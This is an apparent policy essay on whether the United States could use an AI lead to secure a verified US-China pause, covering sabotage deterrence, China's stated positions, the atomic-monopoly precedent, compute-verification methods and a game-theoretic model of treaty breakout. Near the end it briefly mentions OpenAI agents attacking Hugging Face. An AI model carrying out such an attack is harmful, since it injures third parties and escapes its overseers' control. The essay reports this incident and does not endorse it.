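One major objection is that sabotage might not work. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), developers whose training run was corrupted could go back to an earlier copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI, and both continue more slowly. MIRI doubts that a delay would deter a government that thinks its survival is at stake. The rival would then have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

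Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier AI is easy to attack. Data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is poor, and a powerful country could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They add that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, because a country that expects it has to spend money and time on defences.

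Sabotage could erase a country's lead by delaying its companies, even if MIRI is right that sabotage can't stop AI development. If Chinese sabotage set American companies back by six months while Chinese companies kept going, it would erase a six-month American lead. A short lead in models is therefore a fragile basis for a pause.

Another objection is that neither country would know when to act. MIRI points out that AI takes over research gradually, so no single step towards full automation clearly justifies an attack. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold adds that spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government might mistake a new cloud computing service for a bid for superintelligence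 and attack it, or miss a real bid until it was too late. If each side also feared an attack by the other, either might strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't think deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how severe the attack would have to be, and no country has tested the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections that self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. But in Gan's simulated takeoff, half of the progress comes in the last three months, so a government that waited for clear evidence might have only weeks to act.

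Their answer on vagueness is reasonable for threats meant to deter an obvious attack, but it is less convincing here because AI companies carry out the forbidden activity in the same buildings and on the same chips as their ordinary work. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* raises similar doubts about red lines and visibility. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or building large data centres, which are easier to see.

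Sabotage also complicates the case for better security. Barnett and Scher think that mutual threats could keep development slow only if AI projects were secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became immune to hacking, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Protecting American projects from theft would make the US lead last longer, but it might also frighten China more.

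### What China's leaders appear to want

All this assumes that China would treat an American bid for superintelligence as a contest it had to win or stop. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is in such a contest yet. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and no public sign that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States almost entirely created the story that China is racing. Some of these people lobby for technology companies, which benefit from the story.

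China's published policy supports this view. Its "AI Plus" programme aims to spread AI through industry, farming, health care, education and transport. According to The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan with training and technology support* (2026), more than 80% of major Chinese industries had adopted AI by July, although adoption can mean anything from one chatbot to a fully automated factory. A country that mainly wants to use AI could stay several months behind the frontier and lose little.

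But the Chinese government also invests in chips and models, as Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) reported, and Moonshot and DeepSeek clearly want to compete with the best American companies. Official speeches can't settle whether China is aiming for superintelligence, since a government that wanted to reach it first would have good reason to keep quiet. The evidence suggests that China is trying hard to keep up, but not that it has made superintelligence a national goal.

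Xi Jinping warned in June of the danger of a "loss of control" over AI, according to CBS News. In July, he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI was like a powerful horse that needs a rider, according to the official transcript (Xi 2026, *Full text*). The remedies he listed were laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans, none of which requires slower development.

In the same speech he described American dominance as a danger too. Global Times' *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reported that he urged countries to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others". This is close to how a follower would describe the security dilemma. He also said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". The day before, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, had agreed to set up a World Artificial Intelligence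 Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. A follower can also respond to a lead by gathering partners, which could make a slowdown harder if those partners later hosted Chinese data centres.

In an essay two months later, Amodei called for both a slower pace and a larger lead for democracies. Chinese officials responded mainly to the call for a larger lead. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that "confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). An editorial in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that the Chinese government sees a slowdown as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance".

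Chen Yixin, a senior Chinese security official, published an essay the day after Amodei's, expressing fears much like Bessent's but with the countries reversed. He warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political system, ideology and critical infrastructure, and he accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

Some people in China do not share the official view of the risks. Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, wrote that the hidden danger of human extinction is "growing by the day". Wang described the government-backed Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in Shanghai as a respected body that works on safety. Some Chinese experts would therefore take an American proposal for equal limits seriously.

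An American slowdown combined with tighter export controls would look like an attempt to contain China, whatever the motive. Dropping the controls would make the slowdown easier for China to trust, but China would then catch up sooner.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States has once before had a dangerous technology that its main rival lacked. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

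Predictions of how long the American nuclear monopoly would last varied widely. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's known high-grade uranium ore, and Groves believed the Soviet Union had very little. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, expected a capable rival to need three or four years. The Franck Report, which a group of the project's scientists wrote in June 1945, gave the same estimate for a first bomb and eight to ten years for drawing level with the United States. As late as July 1948, the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

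The United States got little from its nuclear monopoly. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 by mid-1948. A few people proposed attacking or threatening the Soviet Union while it had no atomic bomb, but President Truman did neither. When Stalin blockaded Berlin in 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. The same type of plane had bombed Hiroshima, but these were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. In 1946 Congress even ended the sharing of atomic secrets with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Britain then built its own and tested it in 1952.

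Truman's government tried to use its atomic monopoly to get an agreement. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous stage of atomic work. Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June. Violators would face punishment, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

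Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban and destroy atomic weapons before discussing controls, and the veto would stay. Neither government would take the first risk. The Americans feared giving up their bombs and then finding that the Soviet Union was cheating. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors and stop its own research while the United States kept its bombs and the knowledge of how to make more. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission supported the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it went no further.

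A more generous plan might have failed too. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin had put his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build a bomb. Spies inside the Manhattan Project, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had sent Moscow the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians often estimate that spying saved one or two years. The programme also depended on able physicists, enormous spending and forced labour. Some of its uranium came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, sources Groves had not counted on.

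### What the atomic case suggests about AI

The American success in building an atomic bomb changed the course of the Soviet programme. It showed that a bomb was possible and frightened Stalin into doing almost anything to get one. A striking American success in AI could have the same effect on Xi. But American restraint had no visible effect on the Soviet programme. The United States built few bombs in 1946 and 1947, but it kept the number secret, so Stalin could hardly have responded to its restraint.

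Groves's mistake shows the risk of relying on a rival's shortage of one material. Advanced chips are probably harder for a rival to get than uranium, because prospectors can find new ore but China can't quickly reproduce the machines and factories that make the best chips. As with compute today, the American lead in quantity also lasted longer than the lead in knowledge. The United States had around 170 bombs when the Soviet Union tested its first, and it kept the larger stockpile until the late 1970s.

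The current American lead in AI is a matter of months, whereas the atomic monopoly lasted four years, and China already has capable models of its own. AI is also harder to give up than the bomb was, because companies earn money from it and people use it every day. But if AI can improve itself, as bombs could not, a small lead could become far more valuable than the atomic monopoly was, which would make China's fear of it more reasonable.

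The risk of losing control of AI is the difference from the nuclear case that most favours an agreement. Stalin had no reason to think the Americans might lose control of their bomb and endanger both themselves and him, so all he stood to lose by racing was money and lives he was willing to sacrifice. If Xi believes his own warnings about AI, he has a reason for restraint that Stalin lacked. But the quarrel over who moves first could easily return. If the United States asked China to open its data centres to inspection while keeping the American lead as large as possible, the offer would be much like Baruch's.

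## Whether an agreement could be checked and kept

Stalin would not admit Baruch's inspectors, and without inspections the United States would not give up its bombs. An agreement to pause AI could fail in the same way, because a country that stopped while its rival continued in secret would lose its lead for nothing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what inspectors would have to confirm: that each country's declared AI work is what it claims, and that the country does no undeclared work, whether in hidden data centres or on spare capacity in known ones. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which includes frontier AI but excludes small users.

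### Finding the chips

Inspectors would start with AI chips, because only a few factories can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends following chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres, which can be hard to detect. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none left. This needs no new technology, but both governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

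A server could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded request and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Its weak point is the secret key each chip uses to sign its replies. A government that extracted the key could use another machine to reply in the chip's place.

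Concentrating AI chips makes them easier to count. Scher and Thiergart note that if export controls keep AI compute in a few countries, fewer governments have to consent to inspections. Smuggling makes chips harder to count, as Kokotajlo fears, so export controls help inspectors only if governments enforce them well.

### Checking what the chips do

A chip count can't show whether a data centre is training a stronger model or answering customers' questions, because the same chips do both. Electricity use gives a rough clue, since training draws a lot of power steadily for weeks, but climate simulations do too. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar signals. That result comes from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the software on an operator who disguises a training run.

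A stronger method is to account for each chip's time. The operator records everything its chips do, and inspectors verify enough of the record to show that too little time is left over for a forbidden training run. The record has to be nearly complete. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, leaving 2% of the time unaccounted for is equivalent to leaving 2,000 chips running day and night without inspection.

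Inspectors would test the record by choosing entries at random and repeating those computations in a small data centre that both countries trust. They would not have to repeat many. If they re-ran one entry in a thousand and always recognised a false one, a country that falsified 5,000 entries would have less than a 1% chance of escaping detection. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes collecting the evidence with network taps, which copy the data passing between machines, and examining it on computers with no outside connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that intercepts every link between a data centre and the outside world and sends inspectors digital fingerprints of the traffic. The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out of the building, but it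 would not stop the computation itself.

Governments could also limit the connections between chips. Chips need to exchange far more data to train a model than to answer questions in text. Scher and Thiergart suggest fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips and slow links to everything else. Inspectors could check this without seeing any code. The limit will become less effective as developers learn to train with less communication. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections, although frontier models are far larger.

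None of these methods would detect a researcher developing a good idea. Scher and colleagues propose a legal ban on dangerous research as well as a limit on training runs, but the ban would be much harder to check because early research needs few chips.

### What inspectors could use now

People are the main source of information about what a government hides. A secret AI project needs engineers, builders and electricians, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues propose rewarding and protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and relying on each country's intelligence services. Governments could start using these measures quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work against a project with a few loyal employees.

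Baker and colleagues list six largely independent kinds of check: whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence, security features inside chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. If each had a 30% chance of exposing a secret project and all were fully independent, the three that rely on people would together have a 66% chance of exposing it, and all six would have an 88% chance. But a careful government might defeat several at once, so the real chances would be lower.

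| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting data centres and counting chips | Where declared chips are | Available, if governments allow it |
| Measuring power use and heat | Large undeclared sites | Available, but imprecise |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Any kind of cheating | Available, with uncertain results |
| Timing signals to chips | Whether chips have moved | Close to ready |
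| Network taps and repeated computations | Whether records of AI work are true | Early prototypes |
| Meters built into chips | How much work each chip has done | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 more to spread |
| Chips that need both governments' approval to train | Whether a run has permission | An idea without a prototype |

Ansari reviewed 20 verification methods and concluded that those a treaty most needs are the furthest from ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, gives a more hopeful estimate: governments could check AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The two assessments differ partly because Ansari's slowest methods require new chips, while the Oxford scheme requires adding monitoring equipment to data centres and building one data centre that both sides trust.

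Engineers have started to build some of this equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes a pilot in which the firm records the traffic of a rack of Nvidia chips and repeats some of the chips' computations. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such equipment and publishes its results, including the failures. Amodo has an incentive to be optimistic because it builds verification hardware, and a rack is tiny compared with a frontier data centre. Governments would have to rely mainly on visits, chip counts and informants to check an agreement signed in 2027.

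### Plan A's inspection terms

Under Plan A, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, with auditors from both countries in the factories. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that sales records and searches would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Each country would move its chips to licensed data centres called whitesites, where the other's auditors would install monitoring equipment and check it for tampering. The equipment would take one or two years to develop.

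The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement and a decisive advantage. But *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, puts the chance that a secret project overtakes the agreement, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at about 20% over the first ten years. Its median estimate is that China could secretly divert 0.5% of the world's compute.

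The scenario gives a secret Chinese project a less than 10% chance of staying hidden and winning, and concludes that China would not try. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might sign the agreement and cheat anyway, because it would slow America whether or not the secret project succeeded. The objection is fair, although China's declared projects would have to slow down too.

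A small hidden share also becomes more dangerous as compute grows. After compute grows a hundredfold, as it does in Plan A, a country that could still hide 0.5% of the total would have half as much AI compute as the whole world had before the deal. Inspectors would therefore have to account for a growing percentage of chips to keep the danger constant.

Plan A's openness helps cheats as well as regulators. The same author guesses that a secret project could use 38% of all progress if companies published their research, and 7% if governments kept it as secret as possible. The author accepts that openness would help a secret project because secrecy would leave outside experts with almost nothing to examine.

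### Why a country would comply

Inspections have to make cheating a worse choice than complying, at a cost both countries will accept, but they don't have to catch every violation. Gan uses a game between a leader and a follower that have agreed to pause to work out when this is possible. Each country can comply or attempt a *breakout*, a secret return to development. The table shows what a country receives before it pays for inspections.

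| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 (cooperation) | 0.6 (waiting) |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 (breakout) | 1.0 (race) |

These payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 to each country and that control over what follows is worth another 4. The countries split that 4 equally unless only one develops AI, in which case that country gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, while a country that develops AI alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

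Without inspections each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma and trust would not be enough. Now suppose that monitoring would expose a breakout at an average rate of *m* findings per month, and that the other country has a *response window* of *w* months in which to detect the breakout and answer it. The cheat escapes with probability e^(−*mw*). If caught in time, it ends up in a race worth 1.0. Complying is the better choice if

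2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2e^(−*mw*),

which requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.

At that level, inspectors have only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. That is enough to deter cheating because a country that cheats gains 0.7 over cooperation if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught. But if a rival cheated anyway, its breakout would succeed 68% of the time.

Monitoring also costs money. Gan sets its price at 27*m* for each country. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings per month. Deterrence requires at least 0.383/*w*. Both conditions hold only if

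*w* ≥ 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

If the response window is shorter, the inspections that would deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth.

### Why time runs out

Gan defines the leader's response window as the time the follower would need to catch up, minus any time the leader would need to restart. The catch-up time shrinks during a pause, even if both countries respect the pause, because both keep adding chips.

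| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would prefer racing, which has a payoff of 1.0, to paying for enough inspections.

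How long cooperation lasts depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, a window of 3.45 months is long enough, and cooperation lasts until month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. By then the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up, so the game no longer applies. At twice the cost, the countries would need a window of almost 14 months, so they would never sign. Cooperation also depends on how quickly the leader can restart its research. If restarting takes two months, cooperation ends at month 10.9.

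The countries could also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors check it. Gan estimates that this would make cooperation safer and extend it to month 25.5.

The deadline exists only because the compute available to a country that cheats keeps growing. Joint control over new chips, as in Plan A, would limit a secret project to the chips it had already hidden. It would not stop a country from abandoning the agreement and openly using all the compute in its declared data centres.

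China would probably catch up sooner than the follower in Gan's main example, which takes 12 months. If catching up takes 9.1 months and the price of monitoring is unchanged, cooperation lasts only until month 8.0.

These dates are illustrations, since no evidence supports the values Gan assigns to survival, control or monitoring. Greater danger can also make an agreement harder to keep. When Gan replaces the game's risks with those of the simulated takeoff, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart development is therefore not credible, and inspections do not deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4.

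Gan also assumes in the game that being overtaken is a decisive loss. But in Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader, and the leader restarts after 36 months and completes the takeoff first. The deadline therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance for a cyberattack. If it isn't, an agreement could last longer than Gan calculates.

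Gan leaves out false alarms and the secrets that inspectors might learn, both of which would make an agreement harder. The main example also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader. If that window shrinks as well, cooperation could end at month 12.4. But the game covers only one round of decisions, and countries that expect to renew an agreement have more reason to keep it. Even under good conditions, two countries that each expect the other to cheat will both cheat.

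### How much a joint pause adds

In Gan's simulation, a 12-month joint pause is barely safer than a pause by the leader alone, with a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of 29%. The leader does the same safety research in both cases, and most of the remaining risk comes from its own takeoff after the pause.

The main benefit of an agreement is a longer pause. If both countries stop for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe falls to 7%, and after 36 months it falls to 2.3%. These figures apply if the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff. If the second country also continues its takeoff to completion, the risk with a 24-month joint pause is 79%. The benefit also depends on how fast AI improves. If a takeoff would normally last 36 months instead of 18, the risk with a 24-month pause is 26%, even if the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff.

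The 24-month pause is also longer than the 18.9 months that the countries in Gan's model would cooperate at the original monitoring cost. To get most of the benefit, they would need cheaper inspections or a verified promise of equal safety research.

### Agreements between near equals

A lead can make an agreement easier to keep, because it gives the leader time to respond. But a follower that is six months behind and has as much compute as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from breaking the agreement takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and the countries would not sign at the original price, though they would at half that price.

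If the two countries are equal in both models and compute, a secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. An agreement is then possible only if a small lead isn't decisive. If a country that cheats needs the equivalent of 12 months' progress to gain a decisive advantage, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, but if it needs only six months' progress, cooperation never begins.

An agreement is easier to keep when the leader has plenty of time to respond, but a lead can also weaken the follower's reasons to comply. A follower that expects a small share of control after a race has less to gain from cooperation and more to gain from a breakout. The main example assumes that the two countries would share control equally, and cooperation ends at month 18.9. If the leader expected to get 55%, cooperation would end at month 10.8, and at 60% it would end at month 2.9.

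### If the agreement collapses

One of Plan A's authors estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within ten years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains how the plan would limit the damage. If the deal failed, each country would destroy the data centres it had built near its rival, in Mongolia and Canada, to keep the rival from seizing them. Each would then rely on a smaller reserve of chips held in "cold storage", with the reserves sized in proportion to the balance of power before the deal.

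This could return both countries to roughly where they started in compute, but they would still know what they had learned about building AI. It also depends on a government destroying its most valuable machines just as it expects a race to begin, which it might refuse to do if it suspected its rival of keeping a hidden reserve.

How much harm an agreement's collapse would do depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the agreement. Forethought points out that if a race had a 99% chance of killing everyone, the extra compute built during the deal could hardly make things worse. But if the risk was only 10% because a shortage of compute would have prevented runaway self-improvement, the same extra compute could make the world much less safe than if nobody had signed. People who think AI is moderately dangerous therefore have the most reason to insist on compute limits in any agreement.

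### How agreements end

An agreement also needs a way to end once it has achieved its purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of them set specific conditions for deciding that it had achieved its purpose and could lapse. Their provisions for ending mostly cover how a country may leave early. START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed either country to withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests.

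Countries have used withdrawal clauses to leave arms control treaties. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

Finke recommends a five-year AI agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit on training compute. These would cover the dangers of uncontrolled AI, misuse and social upheaval. If the countries could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. They would not have to settle now what counts as safe, which experts disagree about. But companies that expected the agreement to end after five years would spend the final year preparing to race.

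A country could also withdraw with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to react if an outside country started building one. Open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret cheating because the other members can restart at once. Even with the extension, Finke's agreement would last seven years, four fewer than Plan A allows for safety research.

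### The 1987 missile treaty

The best precedent for intrusive inspections is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors checked the declared numbers, watched the destruction and could visit former missile bases at short notice.

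Each country also kept up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The Americans lived at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20, so the Americans X-rayed containers leaving the plant.

The inspections at Votkinsk show that rivals who deeply distrust each other can accept foreign inspectors at a sensitive factory for years, and that equipment at the gate can distinguish a permitted object from a banned one without revealing everything about it. There are few enough chip factories for a similar arrangement, so the treaty is good evidence that governments could count new chips.

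The treaty is much weaker evidence that countries could check what the chips do. It banned a whole class of missiles, so finding even one after the deadline would prove cheating. Under an AI pause, millions of chips would remain in legal use, and inspectors would have to judge how their owners used them. The treaty also removed only part of each signatory's nuclear arsenal, while a pause would restrain an industry central to both countries' economic plans.

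The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban continued. The United States later concluded that Russia had begun testing a forbidden cruise missile in 2008. It publicly accused Russia in 2014, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. The United States could tolerate an eleven-year delay because one new type of missile did not change the balance of power. A country that discovered a secret AI project might have only months to respond. An AI agreement would therefore need inspections that last as long as its limits, and the two governments would have to settle in advance what evidence would entitle either of them to restart development.

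## Using a lead to obtain an agreement

Inspections can't begin until both governments agree to them. A leading country can try to get that agreement by giving up part of its lead as a show of good faith, or by threatening to extend it. Amodei and Kokotajlo both favor combining a lead with an agreement. Amodei's three steps end in coordination with authoritarian governments, and Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before it negotiates. People who favor this combination disagree about what the United States should do first and what it should offer China.

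The terms matter because "both countries stop" can mean two things. If both stop on the same day, the United States gives up little, but China stays six to nine months behind for as long as the agreement lasts. If both stop at the same level of capability, China is allowed to continue until it catches up, which would probably take eight to ten months while the United States pauses. The United States would then lose its lead in models, though it could keep its lead in chips.

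### Stopping first to buy time for talks

In their 2025 research agenda, Barnett and Scher want the world to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt dangerous AI work on demand. They ask how far a halt has to be international, and how soon. One possibility is that the United States halts alone at first, to show that it is serious and to buy time for talks. That would go roughly as follows:

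1. The government acquires the power to stop every frontier developer in the country.
2. It stops them and shows China its reasons.
3. Negotiators work on a joint halt while the United States is still ahead.
4. If they succeed, the halt becomes international. If they fail, American companies restart before China overtakes them.

The first step is easier if AI development is already concentrated under one government, so Barnett and Scher also ask how the United States could centralise it further without speeding it up. This is difficult because subsidies, cheap power and a national project would all attract AI development by paying for more of it. A ban on building abroad might be an exception, because it would bring more compute under American law without adding to the total. Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country, according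 to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same briefing, however, he urged American communities to accept more data centres.

In this design, the lead provides time, but not much. By Gan's catch-up formula, a leader that stops with a six-month lead loses half of it in about three and a half months if half of the follower's progress came from copying, and in just under four months if 80% did. In 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, then took four months to agree on a channel for reporting incidents. A treaty with inspections would surely take longer.

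China would gain some assurance that the United States was not racing for dominance, but it would also gain ground every week the talks continued, which would give it a reason to prolong them. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist at Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, thinks the Chinese Communist Party's aim in this year's summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking", according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026). He was describing the whole relationship, including trade, but the tactic would work even better against a country that had stopped its own AI companies.

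China might also misread the halt. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a disputed area to reassure China. This alarmed the Chinese team, which thought the carrier was now ideally placed to attack. An American halt could cause similar alarm if Chinese officials suspected that the companies were still working in secret or were moving their chips to military projects.

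When OpenAI suspended its most advanced training in September, senior Chinese AI figures declined to follow. That is only weak evidence about how China would respond if the American government ordered a halt and accompanied it with an offer. Sharing evidence of the danger, unlike a suspension, would send a signal without using up any of the lead. The Center for American Progress suggested that American officials open the September talks with a technical briefing on the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and let the Chinese ask questions.

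### Threatening to cut off supplies

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a tougher approach. Like some critics of Plan A, they think China will not accept permanent second place. They therefore argue that the United States should offer a mutual deal and be prepared to throttle China's supplies if China refuses.

The threat makes refusal worse for China, which would have to continue the race with fewer chips, while the offer makes acceptance better because China would no longer face a future in which it was always behind. The United States can make the threat because it leads in chips. In an earlier essay, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) suggested that both countries back a single laboratory, the best in the world, so that neither would be second.

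Trump's December 2025 decision to sell Nvidia's H200 to China suggests how chips might work as a bargaining tool. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, thought that the number of chips mattered more than the decision to sell them. If China could buy millions, it might change the course of the race. If Washington released them slowly and used each shipment as leverage, as it had done with sales to the Middle East, it could keep its overall advantage. He also noted that Trump seemed to have announced the sales without getting anything in return.

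By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, which cites Reuters. The total could reach about 750,000 chips, or about nine times the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. If the United States spread the deliveries evenly over three years, it would send up to about 62,500 chips a quarter, less than Horinger's capacity, and could stop after any quarter in which China broke its promises.

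But China has hardly bought any H200s. Its government told companies to pause their orders and use Chinese chips, Tech Trenches reports. On 20 November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A threat to withhold H200s therefore puts little pressure on the Chinese government, and will put even less on it if Huawei produces a chip to match the H200 in late 2027, as the company predicts.

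The United States has more leverage when it offers things China has asked for. According to Tech Trenches, before the September summit these were looser export controls and access to high-bandwidth memory. Memory and chipmaking equipment would help China more than a batch of H200s, but equipment in particular is a poor reward to hand out in instalments, because the United States could not take back a factory's machines if the agreement failed. Any reward of compute also shortens the time China needs to catch up, which leaves the United States less time to respond if China cheats.

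The United States can't threaten to impose a restriction that is already in force, but it can offer to lift it. It could now offer to lift the November rule on foreign data centres, but this would not be a large concession, because the rule is unlikely to lengthen the American lead much.

Throttling can also provoke retaliation. In 2025, China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the retaliation as massive and effective, and reports that Trump backed down. HeadTopics reports that rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier level in November 2026. China could therefore respond to a cut in chips by cutting rare-earth exports, and the American government might give way first.

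The threat could also make war more likely. *alesziegler's quick takes*, a forum post on AI policy, argues that chip controls weaken China's incentive to avoid military aggression, presumably because a country that can't buy Taiwan's best chips loses less if a war destroys the factories. The added risk of war would be hard to justify if the threat never led to an agreement.

### Pausing only while the rival pauses

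A leader can also make its own pause conditional on its rival's. The United States would announce that its companies will stop training more capable models on a certain date if China's do the same, initially for two months. Before each period ended, each government would check whether the other had complied and decide whether to renew the pause. If Chinese companies did not stop, or later resumed, American companies would resume training.

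This limits how much the leader can lose. Suppose China keeps working throughout the first two months and the United States discovers this only at the end. A six-month American lead would shrink by a little under two months, a serious loss that would still leave the United States ahead. A country with a two-month lead could lose nearly all of it in the same test. A large enough lead therefore lets a country find out whether its rival will cooperate and still be ahead if it doesn't.

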